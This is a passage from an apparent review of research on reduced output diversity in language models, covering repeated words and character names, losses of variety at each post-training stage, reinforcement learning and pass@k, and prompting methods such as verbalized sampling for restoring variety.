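Jiang and colleagues tested one possible remedy, a decoding method called min-p, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.06 when the top token has a probability of 0.6, and 0.02 when it has a probability of 0.2. The method therefore allows more options when the model is less certain. At a temperature of 2, fewer replies were almost identical, but 61% still exceeded a similarity of 0.8.

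They argue from this that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one decoding method is no evidence about the others, and that the original study never tested a change in training. They add that min-p may not increase variety. In an earlier paper, Schaeffer and two co-authors re-analysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected, and found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. An independent re-analysis would be more convincing, since this one comes from the same critic.

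Jiang and colleagues also make practical points in their original argument. They point out that few people use min-p, that it suits creative tasks better than factual ones, and that users shouldn't have to choose a decoding method to get varied answers. These points are reasonable, but providers could change the decoding or add instructions without involving users. Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in the appendices to the current version than in its main text. There they list other decoding methods among the things to test, say that the study doesn't establish the cause of the repetition, and concede that the river-and-weaver picture may be too simple.

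To test the effect of wording, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five variants of the metaphor prompt before seeing any results. In one, they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to think of the metaphor that most language models would choose and then take a different approach.

All five variants spread the vectors out. The poet prompt had the largest effect on effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions the replies use), raising it from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models together. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. New phrasing can therefore make embeddings much more varied when the ideas have hardly changed.

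The labelled ideas may understate the effect. The most common idea's share of the replies that Claude could classify fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest variants. Meanwhile, the share that it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. If many of those replies contained unusual ideas, the variants produced more variety than the count suggests. If they were merely confused, the variants damaged the replies, and the study didn't measure quality. (A later section covers other ways to restore variety.)

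### A million poems

Words and phrases are easier to count than ideas. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 open-weight models write a prompt for every combination. Sixteen models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, then each wrote a poem for every prompt, producing about 1.13 million poems.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's small model Ministral 3 3B used it in 65%. Other common words were specific to one family of models. The word "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models but in no more than 2% of any other model's. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems.

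The poems also shared openings and titles. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS opened 7.9% with "in the hush". Two models from different companies began a haiku about prison with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". Eleven models used the title "The Weight of Light" a total of 1,219 times, although the prompts generally didn't ask for titles.

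Each model answered each prompt only once, so this isn't strictly repeated sampling. But a phrase that begins one in six poems across 3,720 combinations of form and topic is still strong evidence of concentration, because pooling prompts tends to hide it.

Matthews and Hamilton drew concentration curves to summarise each model's whole vocabulary. They left out function words such as "the", counted each remaining word once per poem, and ranked the words from most to least common. They then plotted the share of all occurrences made up by the most common words. They also drew these curves for pairs of rhyming words at the ends of lines.

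| Share of occurrences in the most common 1% | Models, lowest | Models, highest | Published human poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 46.3% | 61.5% | 24.9% |
| Rhyming pairs | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.9% |

The comparison with human poems is weak evidence against the models because the samples differ so much in size. The human figures come from 1,442 poems in the collection of the Poetry Foundation, an American literary organisation, while each model's figures come from about 70,000 poems. The measure is how much of the text the most common 1% of distinct words covers. A larger sample contains more distinct words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text.

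Suppose that the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With 10,000 distinct words, the top 1% covers 53% of occurrences. With 50,000, it covers 60%, even though the rule is the same. Real poems won't follow this rule exactly, so the example shows the direction of the bias but not its size. Matthews and Hamilton could have removed the bias by repeatedly drawing 1,442 poems from each model's output and calculating the top 1%'s share in each sample.

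The human poems also don't have the same balance of forms and topics as the models' poems, and editors chose them for publication, so they come from unusually skilled writers. They are the work of many poets, while each model's curve describes one system. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge the small sample, the lack of balance and the selection, and present the human curve only as an approximate reference. The frequency of "light" or "in twilight's hush" doesn't depend on that curve.

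Besides their favourites, the models use many other words and rhymes, each only rarely. Even Qwen3 4B, one of the smaller models, used 9,817 different rhyming pairs, and Gemma 3 27B used 20,077. Matthews and Hamilton call this concentration laziness, since the models can produce variety but seldom do.

Some of the tail is noise. Qwen models wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems, a formatting fault produced "unwavsystem" in OLMo's output, and many of Ministral's rare words are French. A rhyme that appears once in 70,000 poems is of little use to someone who asks for one poem. It matters more to developers, because it suggests they could increase variety by changing the model's word probabilities instead of teaching it new words.

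Matthews and Hamilton did not judge the quality of the poems. They have withheld the poems to avoid helping developers build better artificial poets, but they released the prompts, so others can repeat the experiment.

### Elara, Elias and other characters

Outcomes are much simpler to define for names, since two characters either share a name or they don't. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each prompt supplied five objects, as pictures or a list of words, that the story had to include in order. Some stories came from ordinary prompts and others from attempts to make the names more varied.

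With ordinary prompts, more than a fifth of a model's characters shared its most common name on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in all four languages. Two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, as often as if the model chose evenly among about 14 names. The rate was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which gave its characters proper names in only 12% of its stories.

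Birth records provide a rough human reference. Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and French birth records, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most frequent names was among the five most popular real names. The names novelists use most would be a better reference, since novelists don't choose names in proportion to births, but it would be surprising if they named a sixth of their characters Leo.

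The study also shows that testing only for known favourites can be misleading. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, the chance that two characters shared one of those names fell from about 7% to 0.2%. Other names took over, such as Hemlock for Gemma 3 27B, and the chance of sharing one of these rose to 1.4%. Someone who searched only for Elara and Elias would think the ban had almost eliminated the repetition. The overall chance that two characters shared a name still fell to about 1.6%, so the new concentration was much milder than the old. But the names also became stranger, and in English the share that appeared in official records of real names dropped from 52% to 20%.

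Readers who compare single stories can easily miss all this. In one part of the study, three readers compared ordinary stories with stories whose names came from a method that tracks earlier choices. This method had cut the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%. In 12 comparisons, the majority judged the names more natural in the more varied stories six times and in the ordinary stories twice, with four ties. These results are compatible with no preference. The sample is small and one reader was an author of the study, but the results fit the general problem with win rates.

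### Comparisons with human writers

*NoveltyBench* (2025), by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, does include a human baseline. It compared 20 leading models with human writers and reported that the models' answers were significantly less varied. To decide whether two answers count as distinct, it uses a classifier trained on human judgements rather than a fixed similarity threshold. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 on human judgements not used in its training. That is higher than the 0.727 for cosine similarity, although the two figures come from different data.

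People may also carry a model's habits into their own work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on this, in which some people wrote short stories on their own and others could use ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, but those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone did.

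This design avoids the main weakness of the Hivemind study because the people who wrote alone provide a human baseline for the same task. But it measures how a model's ideas affect people's writing, which is a different question. The effect probably depends on how writers use the model and how varied its suggestions are.

Later results are mixed. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found that texts became less varied when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025), people saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before coming up with their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but didn't change how creative each idea was. So a model's concentrated output doesn't always make its readers'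 ideas more alike.

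## The same model before and after post-training

A model's tendency to choose 7 or to name characters Elara could come from the text it first learned to predict or from its later training. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can send the same requests to each checkpoint to see at which stage the outputs become less varied. The model's size and design stay the same, so a difference in output must come from the added training or from how researchers prompt each version.

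Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. Preference tuning follows, based on judgements of which reply to a prompt is better. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes two common methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a reward model on the judgements, then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

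Researchers have compared models before and after post-training for several years. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety both among replies to the same prompt and between replies to different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

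### The best model for a given reward

As noted earlier, developers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, typically its own earlier version. If p(y) and p₀(y) are the trained and reference models' probabilities of reply y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

Σ p(y) [r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y))]

The earlier formula for the ideal model follows from this objective. Let q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the objective gives

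β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The first term is the same for every p. The sum in the second term is 0 when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is q. DPO is derived from the same solution.

This solution can turn a mild preference into near certainty. Suppose replies A and B start out equally likely, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of such judgements, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds of A over B are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the best model gives A 98% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this kind of outcome preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

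Variety can also shrink among replies that are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to psychological research showing that people prefer familiar text that is easy to process. They call the resulting tendency in ratings typicality bias, and use a reply's log-probability under the base model to measure how typical it is. The reward is then

r(y) = true quality + a ln p₀(y)

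where a is the strength of the bias. If several replies have the same true quality, the best model gives each a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(a ln p₀(y) / β) = p₀(y)^(1 + a/β)

If a is twice β, the exponent is 3. Suppose raters find three jokes equally funny, and the base model tells them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, so after training the probabilities are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

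### Evidence that raters prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which each reply has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the reply that a base model found more probable was also rated more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5, and chance is very unlikely to explain these results.

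However, a clear reply and a muddled one can be equally correct, and a base model will probably assign the clear one a higher probability. Matching the pairs on correctness doesn't remove such differences in quality, so the estimate may combine typicality bias with a justified preference for better replies.

The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. With a at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. But if the bonus applies to the average log-probability per token, its effect on a 200-token reply is 200 times weaker, and the exponent is about 1.03. The data are therefore much better evidence that a preference for typical text exists than for any particular amount of collapse.

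Typicality bias also can't act where there are no preference ratings, and several of the comparisons below find large losses before preference tuning begins.

### Fewer choices at each token

Yang and colleagues define the branching factor as exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of whole replies to a prompt and N is their length in tokens. A tree with B equally likely options at each of N steps has B^N possible endings and an entropy of N ln B, so its branching factor is B.

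One study compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, drawing 50 replies per prompt at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The prompts asked for answers to exam questions, news articles, stories, texts that avoided certain words, and continuations of random characters. The branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, was typically two to five times as high in the base models as in the post-trained ones. At the start of a reply, the difference could be tenfold, at 12 before post-training and 1.2 after. Overall, post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

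The gap was much smaller on science exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, where Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its post-trained version had 1.28. But even a small difference compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens, a factor of 1.31 corresponds to about ten times as many equally likely texts as a factor of 1.28.

Reply length can also reverse the comparison. A branching factor of 3 over 20 tokens corresponds to about 3.5 billion texts, while a factor of 1.3 over 200 tokens corresponds to about 6 × 10²². A post-trained model that writes long replies can therefore have fewer choices per token and still produce more distinct texts, though those texts may not contain more ideas.

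Some of the narrowing happens without post-training. Base models' branching factors tended to fall as a reply went on, even when the prompt was random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a reply with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Post-trained models started with a lower branching factor, and it fell faster.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. To test this, they used the base version of Llama-3-70B to generate most of a reply, but took a word from the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct whenever the base model was uncertain about the next one. The branching factor dropped quickly. This fits their hypothesis, but replacing words exactly where the base model was most uncertain may itself have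 caused part of the drop.

Karouzos and colleagues' main comparison also changed the prompt format along with the training, because the post-trained models received prompts in their official chat format. They cite work in which chat formatting itself reduced variety.

### Random draws from the same model family

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models for random draws from five stated distributions, including a fair coin, a coin with a 70% chance of one side, and an even choice among five options. Each model answered each request 200 times. The table gives the average total variation distance between each model's answers and the five stated distributions.

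| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A system that always gave the same answer, chosen from the most likely ones, would have an average distance of 0.54. The post-trained Qwen model matched such a system on the average and on each of the five targets, so it had collapsed completely. Post-training made Llama much worse at simulating a fair coin but better at simulating a 70–30 coin, where its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02. None of the three base models sampled reliably either, and all did badly on the two uneven distributions over five options.

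Mistral's developers publicly describe the model's post-training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. If that description is complete, neither typicality bias in a reward nor preference collapse can explain the Mistral result.

Further training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same Qwen base model trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions and replies. Its average distance was 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's.

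Jang and colleagues also controlled for prompt format. They kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the difference between a post-trained model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and the base model's weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. The 0.46 is lower than the 0.54 in the ordinary test, so prompt format may explain some of the original gap, but the change in weights explains most of it.

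Similar findings exist for other tasks that need randomness. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), West and Potts (2025) found that post-trained models did worse than their base models at generating random numbers and in games where a player has to be unpredictable.

### Which stage removes the variety

Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, whose developers release checkpoints from every stage of training. Its average distance from the targets rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Every stage made sampling worse, and the last had the smallest effect. But each stage started from the result of the one before, so the figures don't show what any stage would do by itself.

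Karouzos and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a later model in the series. They generated 16 outputs per prompt for 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between outputs to the same prompt.

Olmo 3 has separate lines of models that start from one base model. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line, which answers without reasoning first, learned from a broader set of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The table shows how variety changed at each stage, alongside Yang and colleagues' branching factors for OLMo-2 models writing stories.

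| Model and measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, embedding distance | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, embedding distance | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| OLMo-2 7B, branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | not tested |
| OLMo-2 13B, branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | not tested |

The Olmo 3 percentages are relative to the base model, so Think ended with 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct with 34%. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in three of the four rows, but the 13B model lost more during DPO. In another set of checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it to about 2.17.

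Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data. A model that imitates solutions from only two teachers will learn a narrow range of replies, which leaves DPO little variety to remove. This explanation is plausible, but Think and Instruct also differ in their starting point. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from the Think model that had already been fine-tuned, so it had to regain some of the variety lost in that earlier step.

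Skobelev and colleagues also provide evidence that the data matter. They found that supervised fine-tuning isn't inherently biased towards collapse. It could bring a model's variety closer to that of the target data from above or below, and the fine-tuned model could be more or less varied than that data, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning can therefore narrow a model's outputs when the examples are narrow, and may broaden them when the examples are more varied.

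Karouzos and colleagues also tested a third group of models, RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because the training doesn't seem to have changed these models much. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's.

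Another possibility was that Think's answers were alike because it reasons before answering. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Variety stayed about as low, while accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks. They conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss alone, but removing the reasoning was the only such change they tested. (The next section covers others, including verbalized sampling, which asks the model to list several replies with their probabilities.)

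### Losing errors and losing good answers

A base model's extra variety may consist largely of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety both among all outputs and among only the correct ones. If the difference in variety between the base and post-trained models disappears among correct outputs, training mainly removed errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct outputs |
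|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The low figure for HumanEval could partly reflect the measure, because embeddings designed for ordinary sentences may miss differences between programs. The correct programs from post-trained models also had more similar structures. But the paper's text illustrates this with structural scores from two different tests, 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base model on MBPP, so they don't show the size of the difference on either test.

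Variety among correct outputs also affects how much a user gains from repeated attempts. One common method, voting, takes the most frequent answer from several attempts. With 16 attempts per problem on GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, although Think had little room to improve. Two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems provide a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct outputs gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7.

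The trade-off is different for stories because they have no checkable answer. Karouzos and colleagues used the embeddings to calculate the effective number of different stories in 16 outputs. It fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Yet a model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The post-trained models are probably better for someone who wants one story, but might not be for a magazine that wants 16 different ones.

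*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict much of this. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, it found that preference-tuned models had more variety than others among high-quality outputs.

Both results can be right if they are counts of different things. Suppose a base model and a preference-tuned model each write 16 slogans. The base model writes four good slogans, all with different ideas, and 12 bad ones that also differ. The tuned model writes 16 good slogans that express six different ideas in total.

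| Count | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas among all 16 slogans | 16 | 6 |
| Different ideas among the good slogans | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that two good slogans have different ideas | 100% | below 100% |

Post-training reduced overall variety and made good slogans more alike, but it increased the number of good ideas a user gets from 16 requests. The second row is the most useful for a customer who pays for each attempt and can easily reject bad ones. The third row shows whether training narrowed the range of good answers, which is closer to what Karouzos and colleagues measured.

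On GSM8K, the base model scored slightly higher even on the second kind of count. Its eight or nine correct outputs out of 16 had an effective number of 1.7, while the roughly 15 correct outputs from Think and Instruct had 1.3 to 1.6. School mathematics problems leave little room for different solutions, though, so this result is weak evidence about slogans or stories.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

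The effects of training on coverage, the share of problems that a model can solve at least once, are clearest in mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained directly from the base model. Their programming and image tests started from models that had already had some post-training.

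The post-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its post-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the model's success rate on its training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell.

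This pattern can arise because training increases the probability of solutions that the model already finds often. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts a problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will include a success only about 8% of the time. The model learns much more from easier problems, and those updates may make rare solutions to hard problems even rarer.

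Yue and colleagues increased the group from eight attempts to 32, which would raise that 8% to about 28%. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They also added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, this should help preserve variety, but pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 became much lower. This shows that the formula for an ideal model may be a poor guide to an actual training run, though one setting with a weak penalty isn't evidence against penalties in general.

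A low effective sampling temperature evidently explains only a small part of the trained model's lower pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until the entropy of its output matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but remained below the base model's.

With hundreds of attempts, a base model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems, those that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, and 23 had at least one such attempt. On a harder competition test, the base model had at least one attempt with correct reasoning on five of six problems, and the trained model on four of six.

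These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the base models' successes on hard problems. They don't show that the base models would keep their lead under stricter scoring, because the samples are tiny and cover only the hardest problems that each model solved. The results in programming were similar, and they are better evidence because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

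The larger dispute is over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods don't, because the trained models solved almost no problems that the base models couldn't, and because the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. But they examined those probabilities on only two problems, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model.

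*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it uses a curriculum, which usually means choosing or ordering problems so that the model can build up to harder ones. This is plausible because a model trained with GRPO can learn from a hard problem once it starts to solve it occasionally. Longer training could help for the same reason. The findings from Yue and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the training runs they tested than about the limits of reinforcement learning.

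Learning from another model's solutions can evidently help a model solve more problems while making its answers to each problem more alike. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In the Olmo 3 study, learning from DeepSeek-R1 and one other teacher model caused the steepest fall in variety.

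### What outsiders can see

Most of these results come from open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence on individual training stages is even narrower, because few developers release the checkpoints between stages. Yang and colleagues note that these are unavailable for Llama 3, and that companies often repeat or mix stages instead of running them in a fixed order. OLMo-2's 7B and 13B models also differ from each other, so a larger model may not lose variety at the same stage.

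Outsiders can usually test the leading commercial models only after post-training. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. On some of their other requests, its top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next one. Turning such a gap into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allowed no more than 2. Post-training probably contributed to this concentration, judging by the smaller models, but measuring how much would need access to GPT-4o's base model.

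## What attempts to restore variety show

If a model compares time to a river in nearly every reply, it may be unable to produce other metaphors, or it may produce them only rarely. Repeated sampling can't easily distinguish these cases, because a small sample will probably miss a very rare answer. Attempts to restore variety are more informative, because if a new prompt draws the missing answers from an unchanged model, the model must already have been able to produce them.

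For short factual questions, asking a model for a list is often enough to get varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions that have many correct answers and measured coverage, the share of those answers that appeared. GPT-4o's coverage was 48% after ten answers and 93% after 100. The less common answers are harder to get when each user asks for only one.

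### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which a system prompt tells the model to write five responses to each request and give each one a probability. If a user asks for a joke about coffee, the model might write five jokes with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A program can then draw one joke, using the probabilities as weights. Another version of the prompt allows only responses with a probability below 0.10, which makes the results more unusual. Five such probabilities add up to less than 0.5, so the program has to rescale them to add up to 1 before it draws.

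The numbers are part of the text the model writes and needn't match the token probabilities that the decoder uses. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method works because a collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it should give its most typical description of a distribution, which can include varied jokes.

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests, measured by average embedding distance. The tests used 30 outputs per prompt, with five per call. On the poem task, the base model of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints, scored 45.4% for variety. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. With the same weights, changing the prompt recovered more than half of the apparent loss.

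Even so, it may not have recovered more than half of the lost ideas. Embeddings can spread out when only the phrasing changes, as the rewritten metaphor prompts showed, and some of the base model's variety was probably nonsense.

Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The comparison included plain-list prompting, in which the model is asked for several answers but no probabilities.

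| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, accounts for nearly all of the improvement for jokes but little of it for poems and stories. For short factual answers, asking for probabilities doesn't seem to reliably help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that adding them to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage at 100 answers from 93% to 87% but raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 92% to 94%. With the original verbalized sampling prompt, coverage was 78% for GPT-4o and 89% for the Llama model.

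More varied outputs can make better training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics questions with each method, then trained smaller models on worked solutions to them. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training with questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

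The main drawback is that the model has to write five responses even if the user sees only one, which takes longer and uses more tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of list also lowered the quality of creative writing. The drop was larger in smaller models, which also gained less variety.

### One list and many users

A varied list doesn't guarantee that different users get different answers. Suppose a model answers every request for a list of jokes with the same five, in the same order. A user who reads the whole list sees five jokes, but if an app shows only the first, every user sees the same one. If the app instead picks one of the five at random, with equal odds, two users get the same joke 20% of the time.

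Pooling the lists can hide repetition between calls. If six calls each return the same five jokes, only 75 of the 435 pairs of outputs (17%) match, so the pooled set looks varied even though the last five calls added nothing new. Each answer in a list also depends on the ones before it, which is how models produced each digit equally often but in a predictable order. To find out what separate users would get, an evaluator has to select one answer from each call using the app's selection rule, then compare the selected answers.

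One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments did select a single answer each time. Models played people whom a persuader was asking to donate to a charity. At every turn, the model listed possible replies, and the program picked one to continue the conversation. The simulated donations were closer to those of real participants than with ordinary prompting. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on the human conversations.

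A program can also choose answers based on what it has already used. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, needed reworded versions of many requests, but single calls kept producing the same stock opening. Its software now gets six candidates per call, each with a different framing, and keeps a valid one whose opening it has used least. This works well for building a dataset. A chat product would need a similar record across its users, because a new session has no record of what other people received.

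### Deriving the choice from a random string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tried to do without an outside program. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to make its choice. For example, the model might write "k7Q", whose standard character codes (107, 55 and 81) add up to 243. To simulate a coin with a 30% chance of heads, the model can divide 243 by 10 and take the remainder, counting 0 to 2 as heads and 3 to 9 as tails. The remainder here is 3, so the result is tails.

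The method brought several models much closer to the requested distributions. Misaki and Akiba measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.693 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows the divergence in thousandths, averaged over ten rounds of 100 answers.

| Model | 30–70 coin, ordinary prompt | 30–70 coin, string | Nine uneven options, ordinary prompt | Nine uneven options, string |
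|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to ordinary random-number software, which scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine options. GPT-4o scored 117.3 in every round, exactly the score of a system that always answers tails, so it must have answered tails all 1,000 times. The o4-mini results are useful because users can't change that model's temperature.

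A model that can't pick heads or tails at random can still write a string random enough to use instead, because small amounts of unpredictability add up across characters. If each character's code is even 75% of the time, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes is even 50.05% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this, along with a result that allows the characters to depend on one another, provided that each remains somewhat unpredictable given those before it.

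The arithmetic can't add variety if the model repeats the whole string. If Claude Opus 4.6 used its passwords as strings and always applied the same rule, its most common password would determine the choice about 36% of the time. Misaki and Akiba found that QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character, which brought the bias back, and that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the calculation wrong. Their test used only 100 answers per round, too few to reveal small biases.

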